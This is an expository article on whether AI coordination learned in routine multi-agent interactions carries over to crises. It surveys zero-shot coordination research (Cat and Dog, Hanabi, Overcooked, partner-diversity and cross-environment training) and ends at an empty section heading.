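# Whether coordination learned in routine interactions carries over to unseen crises

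## What it would mean for coordination skill to carry over to a crisis

In the study of AI, coordination means that separately controlled systems choose actions that fit together. Two driverless cars from different companies have to coordinate when they meet on a narrow road, and so do programs built on rival language models when they edit the same code. Developers rarely train such systems together. Each system learns from its own training and from everyday use, and nearly all of that experience consists of routine, recurring interactions. A crisis is a situation that is missing from that experience and in which failing to coordinate does far more harm than usual. Crises often involve unfamiliar parties or leave very little time to act. Whether what systems learn from routine interactions still works in a crisis is an open question.

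In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" for cases where agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. They count an objective as shared only if the agents succeed or fail together, as teammates do. Two people who want the same prize do not share an objective if only one can win it. Drivers on the same road come close to sharing one, because a collision would harm both far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either.

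A two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss is easier than coordination in one respect, because a player can find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Players with a shared goal have no such guarantee, because there are often many good solutions that fail if people choose different ones. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right. Each is a convention, one of several equally workable ways of acting together, and it works only because everyone else follows it.

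### The Cat and Dog game

The smallest clear example of the problem is a game with two players, Alice and Bob, who are separated by a wall. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game to test learning agents, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) later tested language models on it. Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog with equal chance. She can bail, which ends the game. She can take a penalty to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal too. Or she can switch on a light bulb on Bob's side or leave it off, without penalty. Bob then names the animal or bails. Both players receive the same reward.

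| Alice's choice | Bob's choice | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bails | None | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Uses the light | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light | Bails | 0.5 |

The light can carry all the information Bob needs. If both players follow "on means cat, off means dog", they earn 10 every time, and the same is true of "on means dog, off means cat". The rules favour neither convention. If Alice follows one and Bob the other, they lose 10 every time, even though each is playing sensibly.

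Removing the wall is a safe fallback: an action with a lower but assured payoff that needs no shared convention. It earns 5 as long as Bob names what he sees. To compare it with the light, let *p* be the chance that Bob reads the signal as Alice meant it, and suppose that Bob guesses. The expected reward from signalling is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

This exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. With a stranger who has no reason to prefer either reading, *p* is 0.5 and the expected reward is zero, which is worse even than bailing at once.

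The threshold of 0.75 is harder for a population to reach than it may seem. Suppose that every agent follows one of the two light conventions, always signals, and meets a random partner. If a share *q* follows the more popular convention, a pair matches with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which exceeds 0.75 only when *q* is above about 0.85. Even if four in five agents followed the same convention, the average pair would be worse off than if everyone had paid for the wall.

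Hu and colleagues ran this experiment with agents that learned the game by trial and error. They trained ten pairs separately and matched the Alice from each pair with the Bobs from the other nine. About half of the combinations scored +10 and the rest −10, because every agent had learned to use the light, but some pairs had given it the opposite meaning from others.

### What a good score with familiar partners can hide

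Those ten training runs were self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained alongside. Mixing the pairs was cross-play, which tests agents that learned separately. Researchers use cross-play to measure zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting, without having agreed on a convention. The developers may agree in advance on a general training method, as long as it isn't tailored to the particular game. Ad hoc teamwork doesn't assume even a shared training method, because an agent joins teammates of unknown design, who may have learned in quite different ways. A meeting between two firms' products in an emergency looks more like ad hoc teamwork than like the usual cross-play test, which often pairs separate runs of one algorithm.

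One reason an agent may do well with its partners is that it has memorised a convention. Many examples come from Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must guide one another with a limited number of hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a typical convention, in which a hint of "blue" comes to mean "play your first card from the left". This is efficient between partners who learned it together, but useless or harmful with anyone else.

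Or the agent may have a general skill, which has at least two parts. One is inferring what a particular partner will do. The other is noticing that no convention exists, so that a signal that seems obvious to the sender may mean nothing to the receiver. An agent can have one without the other. An Alice who cannot predict Bob at all could still recognise that the light is ambiguous and pay for the wall, while an Alice who reads people well might work out which meaning Bob is likely to choose. Hayler and colleagues name weakness in both parts as a likely cause of the failures they saw, but concede that Cat and Dog cannot separate the two.

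Success in routine interactions cannot show which of these an agent has. With a familiar partner *p* is close to 1, so an agent with general skill uses the light just as the memoriser does and collects the same 10 points. The two behave differently only when the partner, or something else the convention depended on, changes.

The Hanabi scores that Hu and colleagues published, which are out of 25, show how much a single good score can leave out. SAD is an earlier self-play method. Other-Play prevents agents from building conventions on interchangeable features, such as which colour is which. Off-belief learning starts with an agent that reads nothing into its partner's past moves beyond the facts they reveal, then adds inference one level at a time; the table shows results for the fourth level. Clone Bot imitates human games from an online platform, and none of the other agents trained with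 it.

| Training method | With itself | With separately trained runs of the same method | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Judged by the first column alone, the three methods look equal. The SAD agents used a different network design, so their exact scores are not strictly comparable with the others, but network design alone can hardly explain their fall from 24 to below 3. The middle column does not reliably predict the last one either. Other-Play scores within two points of off-belief learning when paired with agents trained the same way, but about half as much as off-belief learning when paired with the unfamiliar human-like partner.

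### Measuring the fall

Let *S*(*i*, *j*, *e*) be the expected return when agent *i* acts with partner *j* in situation *e*. Where the roles differ, as Alice's and Bob's do, it is fairest to average over both ways of assigning them, as Hayler and colleagues do in their cross-play score. An agent does not meet one partner in one situation, so the quantity of interest is the average over a distribution *D* of partners and situations:

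$$\bar S_D(i) = \mathbb{E}_{(j,e)\sim D}\,[S(i,j,e)].$$

The transfer gap is the fall in this average when the distribution changes from routine to crisis:

$$G(i) = \bar S_{\text{routine}}(i) - \bar S_{\text{crisis}}(i).$$

Subtracting one average from the other makes sense only if both are on the same scale, because a crisis changes the stakes. One workable scale assigns 0 to the parties' expected reward from a blind guess and 1 to the best joint result. In Cat and Dog, that means dividing every reward by ten.

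A small gap between an agent's routine and crisis scores does not prove skill, because the agent may be giving up half the reward in the routine. Three agents in Alice's role show this when the routine is play with copies and the crisis is play with strangers who guess. An Alice who always signals scores 1 in the routine and 0 in the crisis, a gap of 1. An Alice who always removes the wall scores 0.5 in both, a gap of 0. A third Alice signals to copies and removes the wall for strangers, so she scores 1 and 0.5. Her gap of 0.5 is larger than the second Alice's, even though she does at least as well as both of the others in each setting.

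Average scores also hide how often a pair fails to coordinate, which matters a great deal when failure does serious harm. Hayler and colleagues note that a pair which earns 10 in 80% of games and nothing in the rest has the same mean as a pair which always earns 8. They therefore count outright coordination failures separately, and any test of crisis behaviour should do the same.

A large gap between routine and crisis performance also does not prove that nothing carried over, because crises may be harder for everyone. Transfer means that an agent performs better in a new situation because of what it learned in earlier, different ones. Testing for transfer therefore requires a comparison with an agent that lacks the earlier learning.

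Hammond and colleagues made such a comparison in a small experiment. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, and another copy to yield by moving left. A separate model described road scenes to both. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters built the conflict into the training data, so the result does not measure how often real systems would conflict in this way, and the models are now old. But it does establish that earlier learning can make coordination worse, which the transfer gap alone would not show.

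### Five changes inside one word

"Crisis" bundles together several changes that an experimenter can make one at a time.

- The partners may be new. Cat and Dog isolates this change: the rules stay fixed, and only the stranger's reading of the light is unknown.
- The situation may be new. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents in unfamiliar domains may not know when they need to coordinate, or on what. A perfect communication channel is no help until somebody spots that there is something to discuss.
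- The payoffs may be new. A heavier penalty for a wrong guess pushes the 0.75 threshold up. Stakes can also drive the parties' interests apart. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give the example of a pandemic, when countries come under great pressure to renege on agreements to share supplies.
- There may be less time. Messages that arrive late are of little use in a fast-moving setting, and safe fallbacks often take time as well. If removing the wall took longer than the pair had, Alice would be left with the light and the exit.
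- More parties may have to act at once, so that a signal has to mean the same thing to all of them.

Testing these changes separately is useful because an agent that copes with strangers may still fail under a deadline, and a test that changes everything at once could not show which change caused the failure. Testing single changes is not enough, though, since two that are harmless alone may be harmful together. For example, an agent may cope with a new partner when there is time to take down the wall, but not when there isn't.

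### Two positions

One view is that an agent develops general coordination skill by dealing with enough different partners (partner diversity) in enough different settings (environment diversity). Such an agent should stop relying on any one convention and learn to work out what each encounter requires. On this view, a crisis is the same kind of problem as any other unfamiliar encounter, though worse than most.

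Dafoe and colleagues describe human cooperative intelligence as narrow at first, able to solve only a limited class of problems and brittle when conditions changed. In their account, it became increasingly general and can now handle problems such as cross-border pollution and arms control. They offer this history as an aspiration for AI, not a forecast. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but they base this on growing general capability, not varied practice. Hayler and colleagues come closest to making the case for variety. They used an automated search to write a short set of coordination principles for language models, but the principles did not suit every game. They attribute this partly to the small number of games used in the search, and cite earlier work in which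 a broader mix of tasks produced learning that generalised better.

The opposing view is that lessons from routine experience don't carry over to rare, high-stakes cases. None of these authors asserts this outright, but Hammond and colleagues come closest. Despite their optimistic forecast, they expect trouble to persist where decisions take a split second, where communication is too burdensome, or where the domain is new. These conditions overlap heavily with the definition of a crisis. Dafoe and colleagues supply a reason for the worry. They argue that moving to a new way of cooperating differs from keeping up an established one, because experience can no longer show that the new arrangement is beneficial or robust. The parties have to imagine it together or stumble into it. A well-drilled sports team has learned to keep up an established way of cooperating, and its drills may offer little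 help when the game itself changes.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that failures to generalise can spread from agent to agent, so agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. They recommend staged testing that exposes a system to possible harm only gradually. Their analysis covers only agents inside a single organisation, which controls how all of them are set up. The concern is plausibly greater for systems from separate developers, which lack that common control.

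The disagreement is over what routine experience rewards, and it doesn't divide the literature into two camps, since Dafoe and Hammond and their colleagues each offer support for both positions. In Cat and Dog, suppose that a fraction *r* of Alice's training partners are strangers who read the light at random, and that the rest share her convention. If she cannot tell them apart, signalling to everyone earns 10(1 − *r*) on average, which beats removing the wall until *r* reaches one half, so mild variety would leave her habit intact. If she can learn to tell them apart, she gains an extra 5*r* per game by removing the wall only for strangers. With strangers in half of her games, that is 2.5 points, a strong incentive to learn the skill she would need in a crisis. With strangers in one game out of twenty, it is a quarter of a point, which could easily be lost among the other things that affect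 her score as she learns.

The optimist's case depends on training making unfamiliar encounters common enough, and similar enough to real ones, for the skill to be worth learning. Greater capability may not be enough by itself, since Hayler and colleagues found that more capable language models were not reliably better at coordinating with strangers. The pessimist can accept all the arithmetic and still reply that unfamiliar partners are the easier problem, because a developer can always add more partners to training but can't rehearse an emergency that nobody has thought of.

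## Training with many different partners

The most direct way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to train it with many different ones. Researchers have developed this approach mainly in simulated kitchens, where it has greatly improved scores with unfamiliar partners. However, a high score doesn't always mean the agent cooperated, and the tests seldom change anything except the partner.

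### Why self-play settles on arbitrary conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn points only if they pull the same one. Nine levers look alike, and matching on any of them earns 1 point, while matching on the tenth earns 0.9.

In self-play, one learning program controls both players. At first they pull levers at random. Eventually both happen to pull, say, lever 4, and the reward makes them more likely to pull it again. Once both pull it reliably, a player who tries lever 7 alone gets no reward, so the program learns to stop trying it. Switching both players to lever 7 would not help either, because the reward is the same.

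Another training run may settle on lever 7 in the same way. Each run scores 1 point per game when paired with itself, but if separate runs are equally likely to settle on any of the nine levers, a mixed pair scores only 0.11 on average. Partners who have not trained together would do far better with the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play trains agents to avoid that lever because two copies of the same agent can coordinate on any lever, and the other nine give 1 point instead of 0.9.

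### Fictitious co-play

Much of the research on varied partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a model to imitate recorded human players, then trained an agent to work with that model. The agent did better than self-play agents, but the method needed human data, which is expensive to collect.

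In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replaced the recordings with a varied pool of artificial partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has four steps.

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because the runs are separate, they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained one, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners of varying skill at no extra training cost.
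3. Freeze all 96, so that none of them can learn any further.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool, and reward it for the joint score.

In the notation used earlier, the last step looks for the best response to the pool *P*:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{j\sim P}\,[S(i,j,e)].$$

The average is over partners only, and the situation *e* stays the same. Because the pool is frozen, the new agent has to adapt to its partners. When a whole population learns together, its members tend to converge on the same way of playing, and much of the variety disappears.

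Strouse and colleagues tested the new agent with an agent that imitated human players, with skilled agents from new self-play runs, and with untrained agents. They also tried leaving out the earlier versions of each partner and varying the partners' network designs. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Partners in the pool | With the human imitation | With new self-play agents | With untrained agents |
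|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Finished, half-trained and untrained agents | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |

Adding less skilled versions of the 32 finished agents to the training pool more than doubled the score with the human imitation. Partner diversity therefore includes differences in competence as well as convention. One plausible reason for the improvement is that an agent that has met only experts never learns what to do when its partner fails to do its share.

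The test with untrained agents is weak evidence of transfer, because the training pool already contained untrained agents. The skilled test partners were also trained in much the same way as the pool. In a more convincing study with 114 people, the fictitious co-play agent outscored the agent trained on human data and was also the partner participants preferred.

### Making the pool more varied

Separate training runs may still produce partners that behave alike, so later methods reward variety directly. One method, maximum entropy population-based training, gives agents a bonus when the pool's average behaviour is hard to predict. Suppose passing on the left and passing on the right work equally well. The entropy of the average choice is zero if every agent passes on the left, and one bit, the maximum for two options, if half pass on each side, so the bonus encourages the pool to split.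 Other methods train agents to coordinate well with their own copies but badly with the rest of the pool, which pushes each new member towards a different convention.

A pool of training partners can include every convention but have far more partners for some than for others. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) grouped partners by how well they scored with one another, treated each group as a convention, and drew equally often from every group. This raised the score by up to 40% in a simple matching game where some conventions were much more common than others.

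Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most striking recent scores in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. Their method penalises partners for coming close to a chosen state of the game, such as an agent standing at a particular spot. The partners still have to finish the task, so they learn a detour, which varies with the blocked state. The main agent trains with a mix of its own copies and these partners, without being told what is blocked. Over time the method blocks essential states less often, because partners that can't do something necessary, such as picking up a plate, are of little use.

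The next table compares this method with plain self-play and fictitious co-play. Each cell gives the score when agents play with copies of themselves, then the score when they play with agents from separate training runs of the same method. In the first task, four agents must each go to a different destination.

| Task | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 990 / 77 | 987 / 236 | 982 / 957 |
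| Counter Circuit kitchen | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Forced Coordination kitchen | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

Four agents can divide four destinations among themselves in 24 ways, and the older methods covered too few of them. In Counter Circuit, fictitious co-play has almost no transfer gap, but state blocking does better with both kinds of partner, which illustrates the earlier warning about such gaps. This result depended on the detouring partners, without which the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38.

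These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because every test partner had gone through the same flexible training. Kang and colleagues also tuned the method's settings for each environment. But it also outperformed the alternatives with partners trained by other methods, and it had the highest score in all five kitchens with 40 human participants.

### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

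Partner pools expose an agent to many arbitrary conventions. The alternative is to train agents that don't rely on them at all.

Other-play does this by shuffling labels separately for each player in every training game. What one player sees as lever 4 may be lever 7 to the other. A habit of pulling "lever 4" then earns only 0.11 on average, while the tenth lever keeps its distinctive payoff under any shuffle and earns 0.9 every time. If Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and *J* is the joint return, the method maximises

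$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))],$$

where π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies. In Hanabi, the card game with five colours described earlier, *Φ* contains 5! = 120 ways of swapping the colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. A later extension, *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), looks beyond relabelling for other changes in behaviour that leave the expected score roughly the same. Agents trained to withstand 11 such changes still averaged 23.59 out of 25 when their partner's behaviour underwent one of them.

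The 2020 paper on other-play asks which learning rule independent designers should agree on if they can't agree on particular strategies. Its example is driverless cars from several firms meeting in unfamiliar traffic. No designer can do better by switching from other-play to another rule, provided all the others use it. But the tenth lever isn't a safe choice with a partner who doesn't use other-play, because it scores nothing if that partner pulls lever 4. The Hanabi results given earlier are consistent with this concern, since other-play agents did far worse with an imitation of human players than with one another. Sriraman and colleagues object that people often settle on conventions shaped by their own history, even when a more neutral choice exists.

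Off-belief learning aims to prevent conventions that carry hidden information. In its first step, applied to the Cat and Dog game, Bob assumes that the light reveals nothing about the animal. A guess would then earn him zero on average, so when he sees the light he bails and earns 0.5. Alice can predict this, so she expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from bailing and 5 from removing the wall. She therefore removes the wall, and the light never acquires a private meaning.

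Training with a pool of partners and other-play fail in different circumstances. Suppose an agent trains for the lever game with a pool of self-play partners spread evenly over the nine equal levers. In a single round it can score no better than 0.11 on average, however large the pool is, and it never learns to pull the tenth lever because none of its partners do. Over twenty rounds the same training is very useful, because the agent can learn to copy the lever its partner pulled in the first round. Training with a partner pool teaches an agent to adapt, which it can do only if it has something to observe and time to respond. Other-play works in the first round, but only if the partner follows the same reasoning.

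### When the partner adapts too

An agent trained with frozen partners learns to follow, so it has trouble coordinating with another follower. If two agents each copy the other's last lever and start on levers 4 and 7, they will swap levers forever. Products from separate developers could easily have the same problem if every developer trains its system to defer.

Sriraman and colleagues address this by adding partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others. The main agent has to find out whether its partner can change, then decide whether to lead or follow. In the matching game, it typically spent three to six steps trying to move a rigid partner to a more rewarding convention, while most other agents gave in within one to three. Because of this delay, it lost up to 5% with rigid partners when conventions had different rewards, but it gained 10–50% with adaptive partners.

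The gain was largest in Task-Relay, a simulated manufacturing job in which two agents must choose a sequence of tools. When each sequence earned a different reward, the new agent scored 54 on a normalised scale with adaptive partners, compared with 14 for fictitious co-play, whose results varied widely between runs. Many of the other methods' agents got stuck, each waiting for its partner to commit. The new agent's advantage disappeared when the experimenters made partners stop adapting after only a few steps, because leading does not help if the partner commits too soon.

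Training with varied partners may also fail to produce adaptation at all. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a 16-round signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Each Alice has her own code for turning numbers into letters. Bob either guesses the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or bails for zero. After each round he learns the true number.

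If the code gives every number its own letter, a simple strategy guarantees Bob at least 13 of the 16 points. He bails the first time he sees a letter, remembers the number it stood for, and works out the last letter by elimination. Yet as the pool of Alices grew, a single agent trained against all of them became less adaptive and drifted towards a fixed, all-purpose strategy. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the fixed strategy being easier to learn. Adding partners can therefore make the general skill of adapting harder to learn, even though that skill becomes more valuable.

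To fix this, they group the partners by how well they play together, train a specialist for each group, and choose a specialist after inferring what the new partner intends to do. This held up better as the pool of partners grew, both in the signalling game and in Overcooked. The agent still needs to see enough of its partner to choose well. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, therefore trained agents to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. With 12 new partners, their agent scored 249 in an open kitchen, against 166 for the best alternative. In a layout that forces the cooks to depend on each other, it scored 25 against 24, a difference well within the margin of error.

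### Do high scores show general skill?

Whether these scores reflect general skill depends first on the test partners. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as one of unfamiliar data. An agent practises with partners determined by its training method but may meet different ones in real use, so success in training need not carry over. Testing with partners made by the same method as the training pool can hide this problem.

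Wang and colleagues created test partners by giving them extra rewards for particular events, so that one might favour fetching dishes and another handling ingredients. They trained a separate specialist to work with each partner, then chose a set of partners whose specialists behaved differently from one another, because two partners that look different may call for the same response. They divided the tested agent's score with each partner by the specialist's score, so that the agent is not penalised for a partner that no agent could do well with. An agent that scores 60 where the specialist scores 80 gets 0.75.

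To check the result, they ranked five training methods with human players and with several kinds of artificial partner. In Counter Circuit, the ranking with their own partners matched the human ranking exactly. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.6 for imitations of human players and 0.1 for ordinary self-play agents, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five methods are a small sample, but the comparison casts doubt on rankings that rely on self-play partners alone.

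The choice of partner can even reverse a conclusion about how well agents coordinate. Wang and colleagues report that self-play agents do well in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can finish the soup alone. Kang and colleagues found that, in the same kitchen, these agents scored 200 when paired with copies of themselves but 10 when paired with separately trained self-play agents. The choice of partners probably explains much of the difference in results.

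Wang and colleagues also found that, relative to what a specialist could achieve, the training methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Enlarging the pool of training partners also helped less with experts. These results are discouraging for interactions between commercial systems, which are more likely to resemble experts than beginners.

A more basic objection is that a pair can score well without working together. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (AAAI 2026) tested four methods in Overcooked, including fictitious co-play. To measure interdependence, they described each action by the conditions it requires and the conditions it creates. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action has made the second possible. They counted this as constructive only if the onion ended up in a delivered soup and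 the cooks had not merely passed it back and forth.

The study tested 36 people, including five in a pilot, in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make soup alone. The best-scoring agent in that kitchen, trained with a method called COLE, averaged 76 points with human partners but only 1.9 constructive interdependencies per game. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks must cooperate, the same agent averaged 57 points and 11.4 constructive interdependencies per game. Across the human–agent teams, reward and constructive interdependence had a correlation of 0.81 when cooperation was required and 0.19 when it was optional.

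In Counter Circuit, the agents also ignored 70–98% of the opportunities to cooperate that people created, depending on the method, compared with about 37–41% in Forced Coordination. The measure counts any onion left on the counter as an opportunity, so it may include some that people put down only to free their hands. In a test without this ambiguity, a scripted partner kept placing onions on the counter for the agent to collect, and the fictitious co-play agent used none of them and earned nothing.

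If both cooks can manage alone, low interdependence may be sensible with a stranger, because working separately is a safe fallback, much like removing the wall in Cat and Dog. But we can learn little from the resulting score about what the agent would do when neither side can manage alone.

Dividing by a specialist's score doesn't fully answer this objection, because the specialist may also work alone. Kang and colleagues counted collisions per delivery and asked human participants to rate how smoothly they worked together with the agent. State blocking did best on both measures. But an agent that stays in its own area also avoids collisions, and people may be happy with a partner who leaves them alone.

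Tasks that no agent can complete alone provide better evidence of coordination. In Forced Coordination, fictitious co-play raised the cross-play score from 10 to 140, a gain that agents working separately could not have achieved. The four-destination task also requires coordination, since agents earn the full reward only by choosing different destinations. Training with varied partners therefore does produce coordination with some strangers, although part of its success in open kitchens may come from agents working separately.

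Biswas and colleagues also rewarded constructive interdependence during training. Interdependence rose in all three methods they tried, while the task reward stayed about the same. Agents can evidently learn to cooperate more in kitchens where they could manage alone, but the ordinary reward gives them little reason to.

### What stayed the same

Nearly all of these experiments changed the partner and kept the rest of the situation fixed. Strouse and colleagues used the same five kitchens for training and testing, with the same reward for each soup. Sriraman and colleagues tried three sets of payoffs in separate experiments, but did not train an agent on one set and test it on another. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that DeepMind released in 2021, explicitly separates a game's layout and rules, called the substrate, from the other players, so a tester can bring in unfamiliar co-players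 while keeping the substrate the same. Yang and colleagues tested their agent on one Melting Pot substrate, where it had the highest average score of the methods they compared.

Time limits were also fixed. The matching game always lasted twenty rounds, and people in Kang and colleagues' study always had 60 seconds. Most tasks involved two agents, and the larger ones used the same number in training as in testing.

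The evidence therefore covers only one of the five changes that a crisis may bring. Wang and colleagues concede that their test partners depend on a designer listing the relevant events in advance, which is hard to do completely. An emergency may involve events the designer did not think of. Agents trained only with varied partners tend to perform far worse even when the only change is a new kitchen layout, which is a much smaller change than a crisis.

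## Training across many different situations

A developer can also keep the partner the same and change the kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent entirely in self-play but gave it a newly generated task in every game, a method they call cross-environment cooperation. Fictitious co-play averages over many partners in one situation. Here the agent has one partner, its own copy, and averages over situations *e* drawn from a large set *M*:

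$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim M}\,[S(i,i,e)].$$

Jha and colleagues found that such an agent often coped with new partners as well as new tasks, even though it had only ever played with itself.

### The Dual Destination game

Their simplest example is a game on a five-by-five grid with two green squares. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides. Each step subtracts 1 point and adds 3 if the agents are on different green squares, so a pair that has settled there gains 2 points per step. In the fixed version of the game, both squares are equally far from both agents, so there are two equally good plans: red goes up and blue goes down, or the reverse.

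Suppose an ideal partner always takes whichever square the other agent leaves free. In a game of 100 steps, it spends three steps walking and 97 in place. As a share of the 200 points available to a pair that starts in place, this gives

$$\frac{97\times 2 - 3\times 1}{200} = 0.955.$$

Self-play agents did badly with partners from other training runs, as expected when each run settles on one of the two plans. Fictitious co-play agents did better on the fixed grid, because they had met partners who followed each plan, but they failed when the squares moved. Jha and colleagues trained the cross-environment agent on random starting positions and goals, leaving out the fixed grid. With partners from separate runs of the same method, it scored 0.931 on that grid, about 2.5% below the ideal, and 0.966 on 100 other new arrangements. Training it took no more computation than ordinary self-play.

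A likely explanation is that moving the squares makes some conventions useless. On the fixed grid, "red goes up" works every time, so red can ignore blue. On a random grid, red has to look at where the squares are and where blue is heading. Often one agent is closer to one of the squares, which suggests who should go where. The agent also needed a memory of the game so far, and it never scored above zero without one.

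Conventions that don't depend on position are harder to remove. In a variant of the game, Jha and colleagues added two pink squares and rewarded the agents for occupying either both green squares or both pink ones. The agents had to agree on a colour as well as on who went where. The cross-environment agent's score fell by more than half, to 0.404 on the fixed grid and 0.446 on new ones, though Jha and colleagues describe the reduction as slight. The agent still did better than one trained with a population of partners, which scored 0.251 on the fixed grid and 0.005 on new ones.

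### Why a new layout can prepare an agent for a new partner

Agents can fail with new partners partly because a stranger puts them in positions they have never seen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *OvercookedV2* with a variation on the Cat and Dog game. Alice sees one of the two animals and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, one with an odd number and one with an even number. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell which animal she saw by whether the lit bulb is odd or even, so the two players don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Even so, Bobs trained in self-play failed with new Alices, because each Bob had only learned about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all the Alices.

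Gessler and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty in Overcooked was of this kind. To check, they let separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started self-play games from the saved states. They repeated this process ten times during training. Each agent still learned only by playing with itself, so the agents could not develop shared conventions by practising together. Cross-play scores still rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, a kitchen where the cooks move around a central counter, and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, where they nearly matched self-play scores.

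Varied layouts have a similar effect, since an agent that has cooked in thousands of kitchens is less likely to freeze when its partner leaves a plate in an odd place. That would help in a crisis, which is full of unfamiliar states, but it is closer to general competence than to skill at coordinating. Familiarity with more states was not enough when Gessler and colleagues built kitchens in which one cook knows something the other doesn't. All the methods they tried struggled with many of these tasks, especially those where the cooks had to work out a shared code during the game. Similarly, in the original Cat and Dog game, Bob could have seen the light in every position and still not know which animal it meant.

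### Generated kitchens

Jha and colleagues also built a generator for Overcooked. It keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, then places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a delivery point where a cook can reach them. Next it adds a second set of objects, picks starting positions for the cooks, and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. It discards any kitchen whose objects are in the same places as those in one of the test kitchens.

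The researchers compared the cross-environment agent with agents that had trained in a single kitchen, using self-play, fictitious co-play or a method called E3T. An E3T agent practises with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and learns to predict its partner's actions. Each method had 3 billion training steps.

In the five standard kitchens, the cross-environment agent averaged 130.5 points with partners from separate runs. It outscored all of the single-kitchen methods, even though those agents had trained in the kitchens used for the test. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored no points, while the cross-environment agent still delivered soup.

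The zeros are weak evidence about coordination. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained in one kitchen learn movements such as going to the third cell from the left and interacting with whatever is there. If the onions have moved, such an agent can't cook, with or without a partner. It may still adapt well to other cooks in the kitchen it trained in.

The results on Counter Circuit show more clearly what the varied training added. One self-play agent had learned to move clockwise around the central counter and another anticlockwise, and they did badly together. The cross-environment agent could work with both. It also spent time near both pots and both onion piles, whereas the self-play agents seemed to use one pot at most. This made it better placed to take over a different part of the job. It worked about as well with agents trained by other methods as the population-trained agents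 did, so its high cross-play scores are less likely to have come from every run happening to learn the same habit.

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Each person played with several agents in random order and rated them after every round. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play, although it had never trained in either kitchen. The E3T specialist, which had trained in the kitchen where it was tested, scored even higher.

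People nevertheless preferred the cross-environment agents. They rated the basic version the most adaptive and least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues think it may have lost points by going along with people whose strategies were poor. They also observed that it was good at getting out of people's way, so the fewer collisions could mean that it anticipated its partner or only that it kept its distance. They did not measure how much the cooks relied on each other. Biswas and colleagues' results showed that an agent can score reasonably well in Counter Circuit while hardly cooperating.

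### The cost of specialising

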